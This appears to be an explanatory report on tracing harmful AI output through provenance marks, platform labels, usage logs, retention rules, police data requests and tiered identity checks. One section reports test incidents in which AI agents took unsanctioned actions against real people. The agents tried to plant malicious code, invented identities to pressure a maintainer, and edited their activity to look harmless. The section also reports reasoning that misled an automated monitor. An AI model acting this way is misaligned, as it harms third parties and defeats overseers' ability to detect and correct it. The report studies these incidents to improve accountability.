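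In Anna's case, the signer is the company behind the image tool. The record does not identify the employee who typed the prompt, and nothing in it indicates fraud, since an honest advertising agency could generate the same portrait and get the same kind of record. The police could still use the record to find out which company to approach, and the time of signing would narrow their search of that company's usage logs.

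Even these limited guarantees depend on good checking software, and Golaszewski and colleagues found serious flaws in both the specification and the approved tools. In November 2025, Nikon revoked a certificate after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an AI-generated image. Months later, one approved checker still accepted the signature and another rejected it, but neither reported the revocation. The researchers also found that someone could change the displayed signing time without the software detecting it.

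Genuine records can also fail validation, so a failed check is weak evidence of tampering. According to the specification, a trusted time-stamp allows software to validate a signature indefinitely. But an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They report that version 2.3 of the specification includes some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns. Their advice makes sense for a court deciding whether a picture is genuine. An investigator who only needs to know which company's logs to search can accept a less certain answer, because they can check it against those logs.

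### Why a missing record proves almost nothing

Many tools do not sign their output, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove the records that other tools attach. Suppose that half of all generated images start with a record and that nine in ten of those records are lost before a viewer sees the image. Then 95 per cent of generated images reach viewers without one. If 99 per cent of real photographs also arrive without a record, a missing record hardly changes the odds that an image came from an AI model, because it multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96.

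A missing origin record would be more informative if nearly all AI tools signed their images and platforms preserved the records. An unsigned image would then be less likely to have come from an ordinary AI tool, but it could still have come from an open-weight model or had its record removed.

### How often platforms label marked files

Most people will never open a manifest, so they depend on social media services to read the marks and display a label. Several audits have tested this by uploading AI-generated files and counting the labels. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has published two. It ran the first in October 2025 and published the second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, in March 2026. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues repeated the test in September with files from ten AI tools (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

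| Audit | Sample | Share labelled | Results by platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% (169 posts) | Pinterest did best, with 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, posted on five platforms | Varied by platform | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% (36 uploads) | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

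The audits used different tools and platforms, so their overall shares are not directly comparable, but labelling does seem to be improving. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in Indicator's second audit than in its first. Instagram then did best in September, labelling all five test files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. Five files are a small sample, but the rise from 15 labels on 105 images is large enough to suggest that Instagram had changed its system.

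Some labelling failures occur because companies write and read different marks. In *AI disclosure on social media*, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, examined Indicator's March results and found that Meta's image tool recorded AI use in a metadata field that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently did not. OpenAI and Google used C2PA records instead. A shared format does not guarantee a label. In September, TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, although both had valid C2PA records.

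Rijsbosch and colleagues also re-downloaded their test files where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their companies' signals. This is some evidence that watermarks survive uploading better than metadata does. TikTok consistently attached a new signed record to the files it had labelled, so platforms can preserve or replace the information.

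Controlled uploads show how platforms treat intact marks, but someone who wants to deceive may remove them first. To see what happens in ordinary use, the same researchers collected 400 posts with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They judged 43 to be deepfakes (realistic generated or altered pictures and videos that could pass for genuine). Only 14 of the 43, or 33 per cent, had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 47 per cent. The researchers also counted a post as generated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

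Labels can also be wrong. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when their human-made work is labelled as AI-generated. A photographer on another platform may have no formal way to correct the mistake.

### Three marking laws

The table compares the laws of the EU, California and China. It draws on the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, Terms.law and Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025), among other sources.

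| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU; professional users who publish deepfakes or certain texts | Makers of generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users that are publicly accessible in California | Services that generate content; platforms that distribute it |
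| What they must mark | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | AI-generated content, including text |
| Kind of mark | Machine-readable mark; visible label on deepfakes and certain texts | Hidden mark; a visible one if the user wants it | Visible label and hidden metadata |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, for each day | Content removal, account suspension or fines |
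| Applies from | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for the marks of older systems | 2 August 2026 for AI companies; 1 January 2027 for large platforms | 1 September 2025 |

In July, shortly before the duties began, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gave systems already on the market before 2 August another four months to mark their output. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has now expired. The September audits predate the marking duty for older systems, so they cannot show whether it works.

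Article 50 exempts source code, so malicious software needs no mark. It also exempts personal, non-professional use. Someone who makes a deepfake of a former partner out of spite has no duty under the Act to label it, though other laws may apply. Dana does have that duty if the Act covers her operation, because she regularly uses AI to make money and the portrait could pass for a real person. She will ignore it, so the marking duty on the company behind the image tool matters more in her case, because it does not depend on her honesty.

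Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. IPTC (2026) explains that AI companies following the code should use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata. Where feasible, signatories also promise not to deliberately remove existing marks when their systems transform a file. They must offer a free detector and, by 2 February 2027, help users find the right detector without trying every company's. That would remove one of the practical obstacles to tracing Anna's portrait.

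The AI Act does not directly require social media services to label deepfakes. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires the largest services to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels as one possible measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that neither that law nor its public guidance specifies what a label should look like or which detection methods a platform should use.

Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that California's legislature also delayed the start of its law, from January to August 2026. The law doesn't cover text, so it would not have required anyone to mark Marek's translation. It still applies when a model's maker licenses the model to others. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a company that knows a licensee has changed its system so that the system can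 no longer include the required disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

The Californian law also requires AI companies to offer a free detection tool. On 12 August 2026, ten days after this requirement took effect, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of them. A tool that is easy to fool may meet the law's requirements without giving Anna a reliable answer.

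China's rules go further by covering platforms and individuals as well as AI services. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) summarises the platforms' duties as verifying, disclosing and preserving the labels. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) explains that nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The word "maliciously" means that enforcers must again judge intent, because a user who crops out a label may want to deceive people or may only want a tidier picture.

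Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that, to comply with the rules, Zhipu AI's chatbot displays an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. If Marek had used it, he would have had to delete the disclaimer before a colleague sent the message to Anna. Deleting it takes a few seconds, but he would have found it harder to claim afterwards that he had done so by accident.

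The penalties are less clear than in the other two laws. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *China's AI Content Labeling Revolution*, a compliance guide, lists the ones in the table. It also describes dividing content into confirmed, possible and suspected AI material. Labels that showed these levels would be more useful to an investigator than a yes or no, because they would show how strong the platform's evidence was.

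### Do marks only catch honest people?

Critics of marking can object that someone planning fraud will choose an unmarked tool or remove the mark, so the system mostly records what honest people do. The September audit gives this objection some support. Platforms labelled AI content more often when researchers had found it through search terms such as "madewithai", which suggest that the poster was open about using AI. In the political and crisis-related posts, where deception matters most, platforms failed to label about two thirds of the deepfakes.

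But many people who do harm with AI are not careful. Among the 141 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues identified, 31 had a visible sign of AI use in the picture. In 14 of these, the only sign was a small Gemini logo in the corner, which the people who posted them had not cropped out. A teenager who makes a humiliating picture of a classmate in a popular app may also leave the app's marks in place, and the school could then learn which app produced it. An organised group like Dana's can take an extra step to remove the marks from every portrait, so marks will deter it much less.

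Signing also helps honest sources regardless of what criminals do. If a newspaper signs its photographs and somebody circulates an altered copy, readers can compare the copy with the signed original. This may be the more lasting benefit, because the newspaper wants its record to survive and can publish the signed version on its own site.

Incomplete labelling can also mislead people. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label, and less likely to believe true claims presented with AI-generated material. If platforms label a third of deepfakes, the other two thirds may gain credibility. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) warns against treating an unlabelled post as free of AI. Marks still give investigators leads and help protect honest publishers, but platforms should not present their labels as a complete guide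 to what is real.

### When a record identifies the maker

A C2PA record can include a name but doesn't have to. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* defines a statement that creates a "non-repudiable" link between a named person or organisation and a file, which the signer can't plausibly deny later. A press photographer may want this as proof of authorship, but the same proof could lead to the arrest of someone who secretly films soldiers firing on a crowd if the authorities obtained the file.

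Leaving a photographer's name out of a signed origin record may not protect her, because the record may still contain a time and location that place her at the scene. If her camera uses the same certificate for every picture, one photograph published under her name could also link her to those she published anonymously. These dangers follow from the design of the records, but documented cases are hard to find.

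Removing metadata during upload would hinder an investigator in Anna's case, but it could protect this person. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs while protecting privacy, cites earlier work on Facebook's removal of metadata for privacy reasons. A rule requiring platforms to keep every record intact would help trace AI-generated fraud, but it could also expose people who never realised what their phones had recorded.

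C2PA's designers have sometimes weakened security to protect privacy. A signer may leave a photograph's location out of the hash so that someone can delete it later without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues object that software then cannot detect a false location, and propose additional signatures for such deletions. C2PA also made checks for revoked certificates optional because asking an issuer about one certificate can reveal that somebody is examining a file signed with it. The researchers would prefer published lists of revoked certificates, which a viewer can consult without revealing which file she is checking.

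Records about AI-generated content can avoid much of this problem, because a label only needs to state that an AI system produced the file. The EU code, as IPTC describes it, encourages companies to omit privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user requests it, and to keep any they include separate from the AI mark. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) instead proposes embedding information that identifies the user in the content itself, so that investigators can trace the content after misuse. This would bring investigators closer to a person than an ordinary C2PA record would, but like an account number in a watermark, it could also expose anonymous critics. With an ordinary record, investigators must ask the company that signed it which account made the image, and the company can answer only if it still has the log.

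## What records of use are kept, and who can see them?

Usage logs are often the only link between a harmful output and an account. An investigation can therefore fail if the company recorded too little or deleted the relevant entry before anyone asked for it.

### What a useful log contains

Suppose that Marek translated the investment offer in the developer's own chatbot. A full log entry might look like this invented one.

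| Field | Marek's entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Account | His colleague's email address and payment card, and the office's network address | Who controls the account |
| Time | 14:02:10, coordinated universal time | Whether the request came shortly before Anna received the message |
| Model version | The exact release and its safety settings | Which safeguards and which watermark applied |
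| Prompt | The English sales pitch and the request to translate it | What Marek asked for |
| Output | The Portuguese text | Whether it matches Anna's message |
| Tool actions | None | Whether the model did anything outside the chat, such as sending an email |
| Safety flags | A fraud score below the threshold | What the company's software noticed |
| Reviewer decisions | None | What staff knew, and when |

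The output is worth storing even though the company could run the prompt again. Models generate text partly at random, so a second run would probably give a different translation, which an investigator could not match word for word with Anna's message.

The last two fields concern the company's own conduct. One dispute in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits is whether two reviewers recommended calling the Canadian authorities in June 2025. A dated note of what each reviewer read and recommended would be far better evidence of that than the chats.

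### What the developer and the deployer each hold

If Marek used the small software firm's writing tool instead, the developer and the firm would each hold part of this entry. The developer would have the time, the model version, the text sent to its model, the answer and its own safety flags, all recorded under the firm's account. The firm would have Marek's login, network address and payment details, his request as he typed it, without the instructions the tool added, and a record of what the tool did with the translation.

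OpenAI recommends an optional code for each end user, which connects the two sets of records. The firm can make Marek's code by running his email address through a hash function. The same address always produces the same code, so the developer could link 400 similar sales pitches to one person. Anthropic also makes these codes optional and advises deployers to hash any they send. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a service that relays requests to several developers passes the codes on.

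The codes are most useful when a developer wants to stop someone. If a deployer's requests repeatedly exceed a risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts the whole organisation off from GPT-5. If the deployer sends codes, OpenAI can block only Marek's, and the deployer can then match that code to his login in its own records and decide what else to do.

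OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual code, even if it blocked the customer by mistake. A block also achieves little if the firm lets Marek register again with another address. The codes do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so if a firm sends them with text requests but forgets to do so with image requests, the images have no identifiable user.

A hashed address is also not fully anonymous, because anyone who has a list of email addresses and knows how the firm made its codes can hash each address and look for a match. That could help an investigator who already suspects Marek, but it could also expose an innocent customer if the codes leaked. Adding a secret value to each address before hashing it prevents this guessing.

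According to Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a platform that deploys Anthropic's models can register its end customers and name the relevant one in each request. Anthropic keeps these profiles until the platform deletes them.

### How long the companies keep their logs

The table compares the main terms. Anthropic's terms come from its *How long do you store my data?* (for consumers), *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*. OpenAI's terms for business customers come from its developer documentation.

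| Type of use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Business use through the programming interface | Up to 30 days by default | Up to 30 days by default |
| Zero-retention customers | No prompts or answers after processing, with exceptions | No prompts or answers after processing, with exceptions |
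| Flagged material | Longer than 30 days if the law requires it, or if reasonably necessary to protect the service or other people | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 years |

Many frauds can take more than thirty days to discover. If Anna pays on the first day and finds on the fortieth that she cannot withdraw her money, the log from the programming interface may already be gone. The company would have kept it longer if a classifier had flagged Marek's request, but classifiers tend to miss polite sales pitches like his. Companies therefore keep records longest for misuse they have already noticed, even though victims who come forward late are more likely to be reporting misuse that the companies missed.

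Anthropic can keep a flagged conversation's safety score for up to five years after it deletes the text. During those years, the company can show that a classifier flagged the user, but nobody can read the conversation to check whether the flag was right.

How long OpenAI keeps records also depends on the feature. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days when a customer generates speech, but keeps none when a customer turns a recording into text. OpenAI would therefore have a record of a cloned voice for a month, but no record of the content of a stolen phone call that someone had transcribed.

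A user's employer may have more records than the developer does. Anthropic lets organisations monitor their staff through a compliance interface, whose activity feed goes back six years. It also stores transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines in apps such as Claude Code, for six years by default and for less time for some customers. These records could help an honest company investigate a dishonest employee, but they would be less useful against Dana, who would probably administer her own office's account.

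An investigator may need to request records from a cloud company rather than the model's developer. When a business uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers, the retained data stays with Amazon.

### Zero retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier store their clients' information, so developers offer approved customers zero retention. Despite the name, developers still keep some data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

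In June 2026 Anthropic largely withdrew the option to avoid data retention for its most capable models. It now keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, though some business customers have a temporary exemption. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

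Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's approach with the one OpenAI took in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across them. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the problem's category and severity but never sees the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the evidence.

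In September, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Software examines a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, while the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee has to review them.

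Both designs work well when the customer is honest. If a thief steals a bank's access code, the bank wants to find the thief, and its security staff can read the relevant conversations. But if the customer is the culprit, they control the evidence. OpenAI could cut off such a customer based on an alert, but it could not show a court what the customer had written.

The companies reduce this risk by approving customers before granting them zero retention, and OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models. Under its "Safety Retention" arrangement, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. It promises customers written notice in advance, which is fair to honest businesses but also gives dishonest ones time to move their work elsewhere.

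### Finding patterns without reading every chat

Companies can also study large numbers of stored conversations without showing most of them to staff. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) describe such a system in *Clio*. A model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Other software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, because a description of a rare topic might identify someone. The model then checks the descriptions for private information and arranges them in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

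Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used prompts with a similar structure. A classifier that looks at one message at a time will miss this kind of coordinated misuse.

The privacy protections also limit what Clio can find. If Dana's office has too few accounts to form its own group, its requests would be included in a large, harmless group about translating business documents. A group's description also gives analysts the topic of the requests but not their purpose. To act against anyone, the company has to trace the group back to particular accounts and examine them, which it can do only if it has kept the underlying records.

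### Laws that lengthen retention

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for at least six months. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, meaning companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty.

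These duties do not cover most of the misuse discussed here. The Act treats a system as high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or policing, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. A general chatbot that translates sales pitches is normally outside that category. The duties have also not begun yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment delaying the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

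EU data protection law, by contrast, limits the records a company may keep. A company should collect only the personal data it needs, a principle called data minimisation, and must not keep the data longer than necessary. The AI Act does not fully resolve the conflict. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. A company could satisfy both laws by logging events, such as the time of a decision and the version of the model, without storing every word. Such a log would help an engineer find a fault but give an investigator little evidence of what a user intended.

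Courts can also override a deletion schedule. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued in 2025 that chats OpenAI was deleting might contain evidence. On 13 May a magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied to ChatGPT's free plan and most of its paid plans, and to business customers of the API without a zero-retention agreement. It applied even if a user had deleted a chat or a privacy law required deletion.

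OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

Nobody suspected these millions of users of anything, but their chats became potential evidence in a dispute between two companies because the logs existed. The order did not affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had no chats of theirs to preserve. Critics of longer retention can reasonably cite this case, since logs kept for catching criminals are also available for other purposes.

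### What governments can obtain

Police normally need legal authority to obtain a user's records. Under the policy OpenAI has applied since January 2026, US authorities need at least a subpoena, a formal demand that often requires no judge's approval, to obtain non-content data such as a name, email address or payment details. For content, meaning what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced, they need a search warrant or its equivalent. To get a US warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

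In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, OpenAI may disclose data without the usual legal process. The agency requesting the data has to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for that process and show how the data would help. OpenAI then decides whether to comply. In a police referral, OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
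|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has the latest figures, which give the number of requests but not how many led to disclosure. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI published both. It disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, affecting 307 accounts; 62 of the 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts; and one of the ten emergency requests, affecting one account. These totals exclude US national security demands, which the government allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the same period was 0 to 249.

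Anthropic received far fewer requests in those six months. It provided data in response to seven of 20 non-content requests and both content requests, and received no emergency requests.

Non-content requests to OpenAI nearly tripled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The number of users may have grown, and more detectives may have realised that companies keep chatbot records, so the increase does not show that misuse tripled. The totals also do not separate AI misuse from other crimes. The police may want a murder suspect's chats for the same reason they want his search history, even if the model did nothing to help him.

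Suppose the Portuguese police take up Anna's case and Marek lives in the European Union. OpenAI provides his service through its Irish company. That company's policy is to refer foreign police to government-to-government channels such as mutual legal assistance, though it sometimes accepts legal process from their own country. Any request must clearly identify the account, so the police would first have to trace it from Anna's message.

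Police may run out of time to obtain a log, because mutual legal assistance can take months and the company may keep the log for only 30 days. They can send a preservation request, which asks the company to set aside records it has not already deleted while police obtain the proper authority. OpenAI's US company will preserve data for 90 days and extend this once for another 90. Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

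OpenAI normally tells users before it gives a government their data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. It also accepts valid civil subpoenas from private parties (OpenAI, 2026), so Anna's lawyer might obtain some account details in a lawsuit, though Marek or his colleague would probably hear about the request first.

### Has anyone changed the log?

A company that faces a lawsuit may be tempted to alter its own records, and an employee may want to hide that he read an ex-partner's chats. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. The software gives each log entry a code, which it calculates from the entry and the previous entry's code:

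code 1 = hash(entry 1)

code 2 = hash(entry 2 + code 1)

code 3 = hash(entry 3 + code 2)

The plus sign here means joining the two pieces of text. Suppose an employee later changes the account number in the first entry from 731 to 713. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Original entry | Stored code | Code recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:02, account 731 requests a translation | 7f3a | 5d08 |
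| 2. 14:03, classifier flags possible fraud | c21e | e6f9 |
| 3. 16:30, reviewer dismisses the flag | 90b4 | 1a77 |

An auditor who recalculates the first code gets 5d08, which does not match the stored 7f3a. If the employee has also replaced the first stored code with 5d08, the mismatch moves to the second entry, because its code depends on the first code. Replacing the second code moves the mismatch to the third entry.

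An employee who can rewrite the whole log can replace all three codes so that the chain still looks consistent. The auditor can catch this only with a copy of the original final code, 90b4, that the employee could not reach. The company therefore has to send its latest code regularly to somebody outside its control, such as an auditor or a regulator. The auditor can also use the outside copy to detect whether anyone has removed entries from the end of the chain, as long as the company sent the code after adding them.

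A hash chain cannot prove that the company recorded every request. If the software never recorded Marek's request, the other entries would still form a valid chain with no visible gap. The chain also preserves a false entry as securely as a true one. An investigator who suspects a missing entry needs a second source, such as the deployer's records or the bill for the tokens the model processed.

The software can delete a conversation after 30 days without breaking the chain if it calculates each code from a hash of the conversation, rather than from the conversation itself, and keeps the hash. If somebody later produces an exact copy of the conversation, an investigator can hash the copy and compare the result with the stored hash.

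Anthropic says it keeps a "tamper-proof log" of every time its staff read retained conversations from its most capable models, and that the reviewers cannot suppress or modify the log. This protects users from employees reading their conversations out of curiosity, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic about the log's design unless someone independent inspects it.

### What the user ordered and what the model chose

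When someone asks a model for a translation, the output is close to what they requested. But an agent may take thousands of steps towards a goal, including steps that nobody asked for. If a log attributes all of them to the account holder, someone reading it could wrongly conclude that the account holder planned each one.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models on a simulated network. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

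In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a service where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

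Someone who saw only the GitHub accounts would reasonably have suspected a human attacker. AISI could correct that impression because it had the transcripts, which recorded its staff's instructions and the agent's actions. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But its operators had given it internet access, had not forbidden it to manipulate people, and in some runs had used a faulty prompt that made the exercise seem impossible within its limits.

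An action log needs separate fields for what the operator ordered, what the operator permitted and what the agent did. If Dana tells an agent to persuade Anna to deposit €3,000, and the agent forges a letter from a financial regulator, the log should show that Dana ordered the fraud and that the agent forged the letter without being told to. If she approved the letter before the agent sent it, the log should show that too.

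Such a log also has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it. In this incident, the agent could rewrite its own activity on GitHub, so investigators needed a separate copy. One agent also left behind accounts that later agents found and used, so a GitHub account was not enough to identify a run. The log therefore has to link every action to a particular run of a particular model.

Although the records were good, AISI took three days to notice the unsanctioned activity. It began on 25 July, and on 28 July general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself for this behaviour as it ran.

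Anthropic found an even older case in its own archives. It had already disclosed three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during tests. In August it discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other case of similar severity. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the January incident this way.

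Many logs also include the model's written reasoning, but this may not show why it acted. Anthropic initially accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it believed it was in a simulation, but later withdrew that conclusion. When its researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An automated monitor would also have missed the incident because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

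The reasoning in a log may not be the model's own words. The Record reports that in the AISI case a smaller model summarised Mythos 5's reasoning and at one point appeared to refuse to continue because the plans involved social engineering. An investigator should know whether the text is the original or a summary, and should treat either as model output, not as proof of why the model acted.

### Models that leave the developer no log

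When someone runs an open-weight model privately, its developer has no log of that use, so it cannot search for Anna's message, produce the prompts in response to a warrant or preserve records for the police.

The chat program on Marek's computer may save a history of its own, but he could delete or edit it before the police seized the computer.

The AI Act's logging duties can apply to a business even if it uses an open-weight model. From December 2027, a bank that uses one in a credit-scoring system will have to keep the system's logs, but an office will have no such duty when it uses one to translate a sales pitch.

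## What do identity checks and restricted access achieve?

Even a perfect log only leads to an account, and Marek's was in a colleague's name. A company can reduce this problem by checking who its users are. It can also use those checks to decide what each user may do, which is known as tiered access. If a request for an exploit could come from an attacker or a defender, the company can ask for evidence about the person and give its riskiest capabilities only to people who supply it.

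Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now directs higher-risk dual-use hacking requests to a programme that verifies security professionals. They found that common techniques such as deceptive emails appeared about as often among the highest-risk banned users as among the lowest-risk ones.

### What each check proves

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Someone with access to the card paid | Whether the cardholder is the user |
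| Government photo ID and a live selfie | The applicant matches the document | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Hardware security key | Whoever signed in had a particular device | Who was holding the device |
| Company registration and work email | The company exists and the applicant has an address there | Whether its business is honest |
| Professional certificate or published research | The applicant has relevant skills | How the applicant will use them |
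| Letter from a university or other sponsor | An institution vouches for the applicant | How closely the sponsor supervises the work |
| Permission from a system's owner | The owner agreed to a test | Whether the tester stays within the agreement |

Dana could pass several of these checks if her office is a registered company that pays its bills, and Marek presumably has a passport. The checks would give the police someone to question and hold to account, but they would not show that the translation was for a fraud. Investigators would still have to infer that from what the person does. The owner's permission comes closest to showing purpose, because it concerns a particular piece of work and separates a security test from a break-in.

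Identity evidence can still change the odds greatly. In the earlier example, the odds that a flagged user was malicious were 1 to 105, and a claim to be a security student barely changed them. Suppose that 60 per cent of harmless flagged users could prove their identity and profession, but only 2 per cent of malicious ones could. Proof would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.6, or one thirtieth, and the odds for a user who supplied it would fall to 1 to 3,150. This benefit depends on few malicious users being able to pass the check, and criminals have more reason to obtain good documents once those documents give access to a better hacking tool.

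### One model behind two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The programme later quadrupled in size (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic kept the model from the public because, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, neither the company nor any other developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse.

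Anthropic currently sets safeguards by user instead of offering separate models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. The restrictions make little difference to ordinary users on at least one test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent on a set of scientific tasks, and attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards.

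OpenAI's main scheme is Daybreak Trusted Access, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber. The table compares its tiers with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID; registration details for organisations; a description of the work | Analysing malicious software, responding to incidents, confirming weaknesses |
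| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The above, plus proof of professional testing and a statement that staff have had background checks | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | The above, plus authority to test critical systems; reviewed with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
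| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | ID check and hardware key for individuals; a separate review for organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work, on some models |
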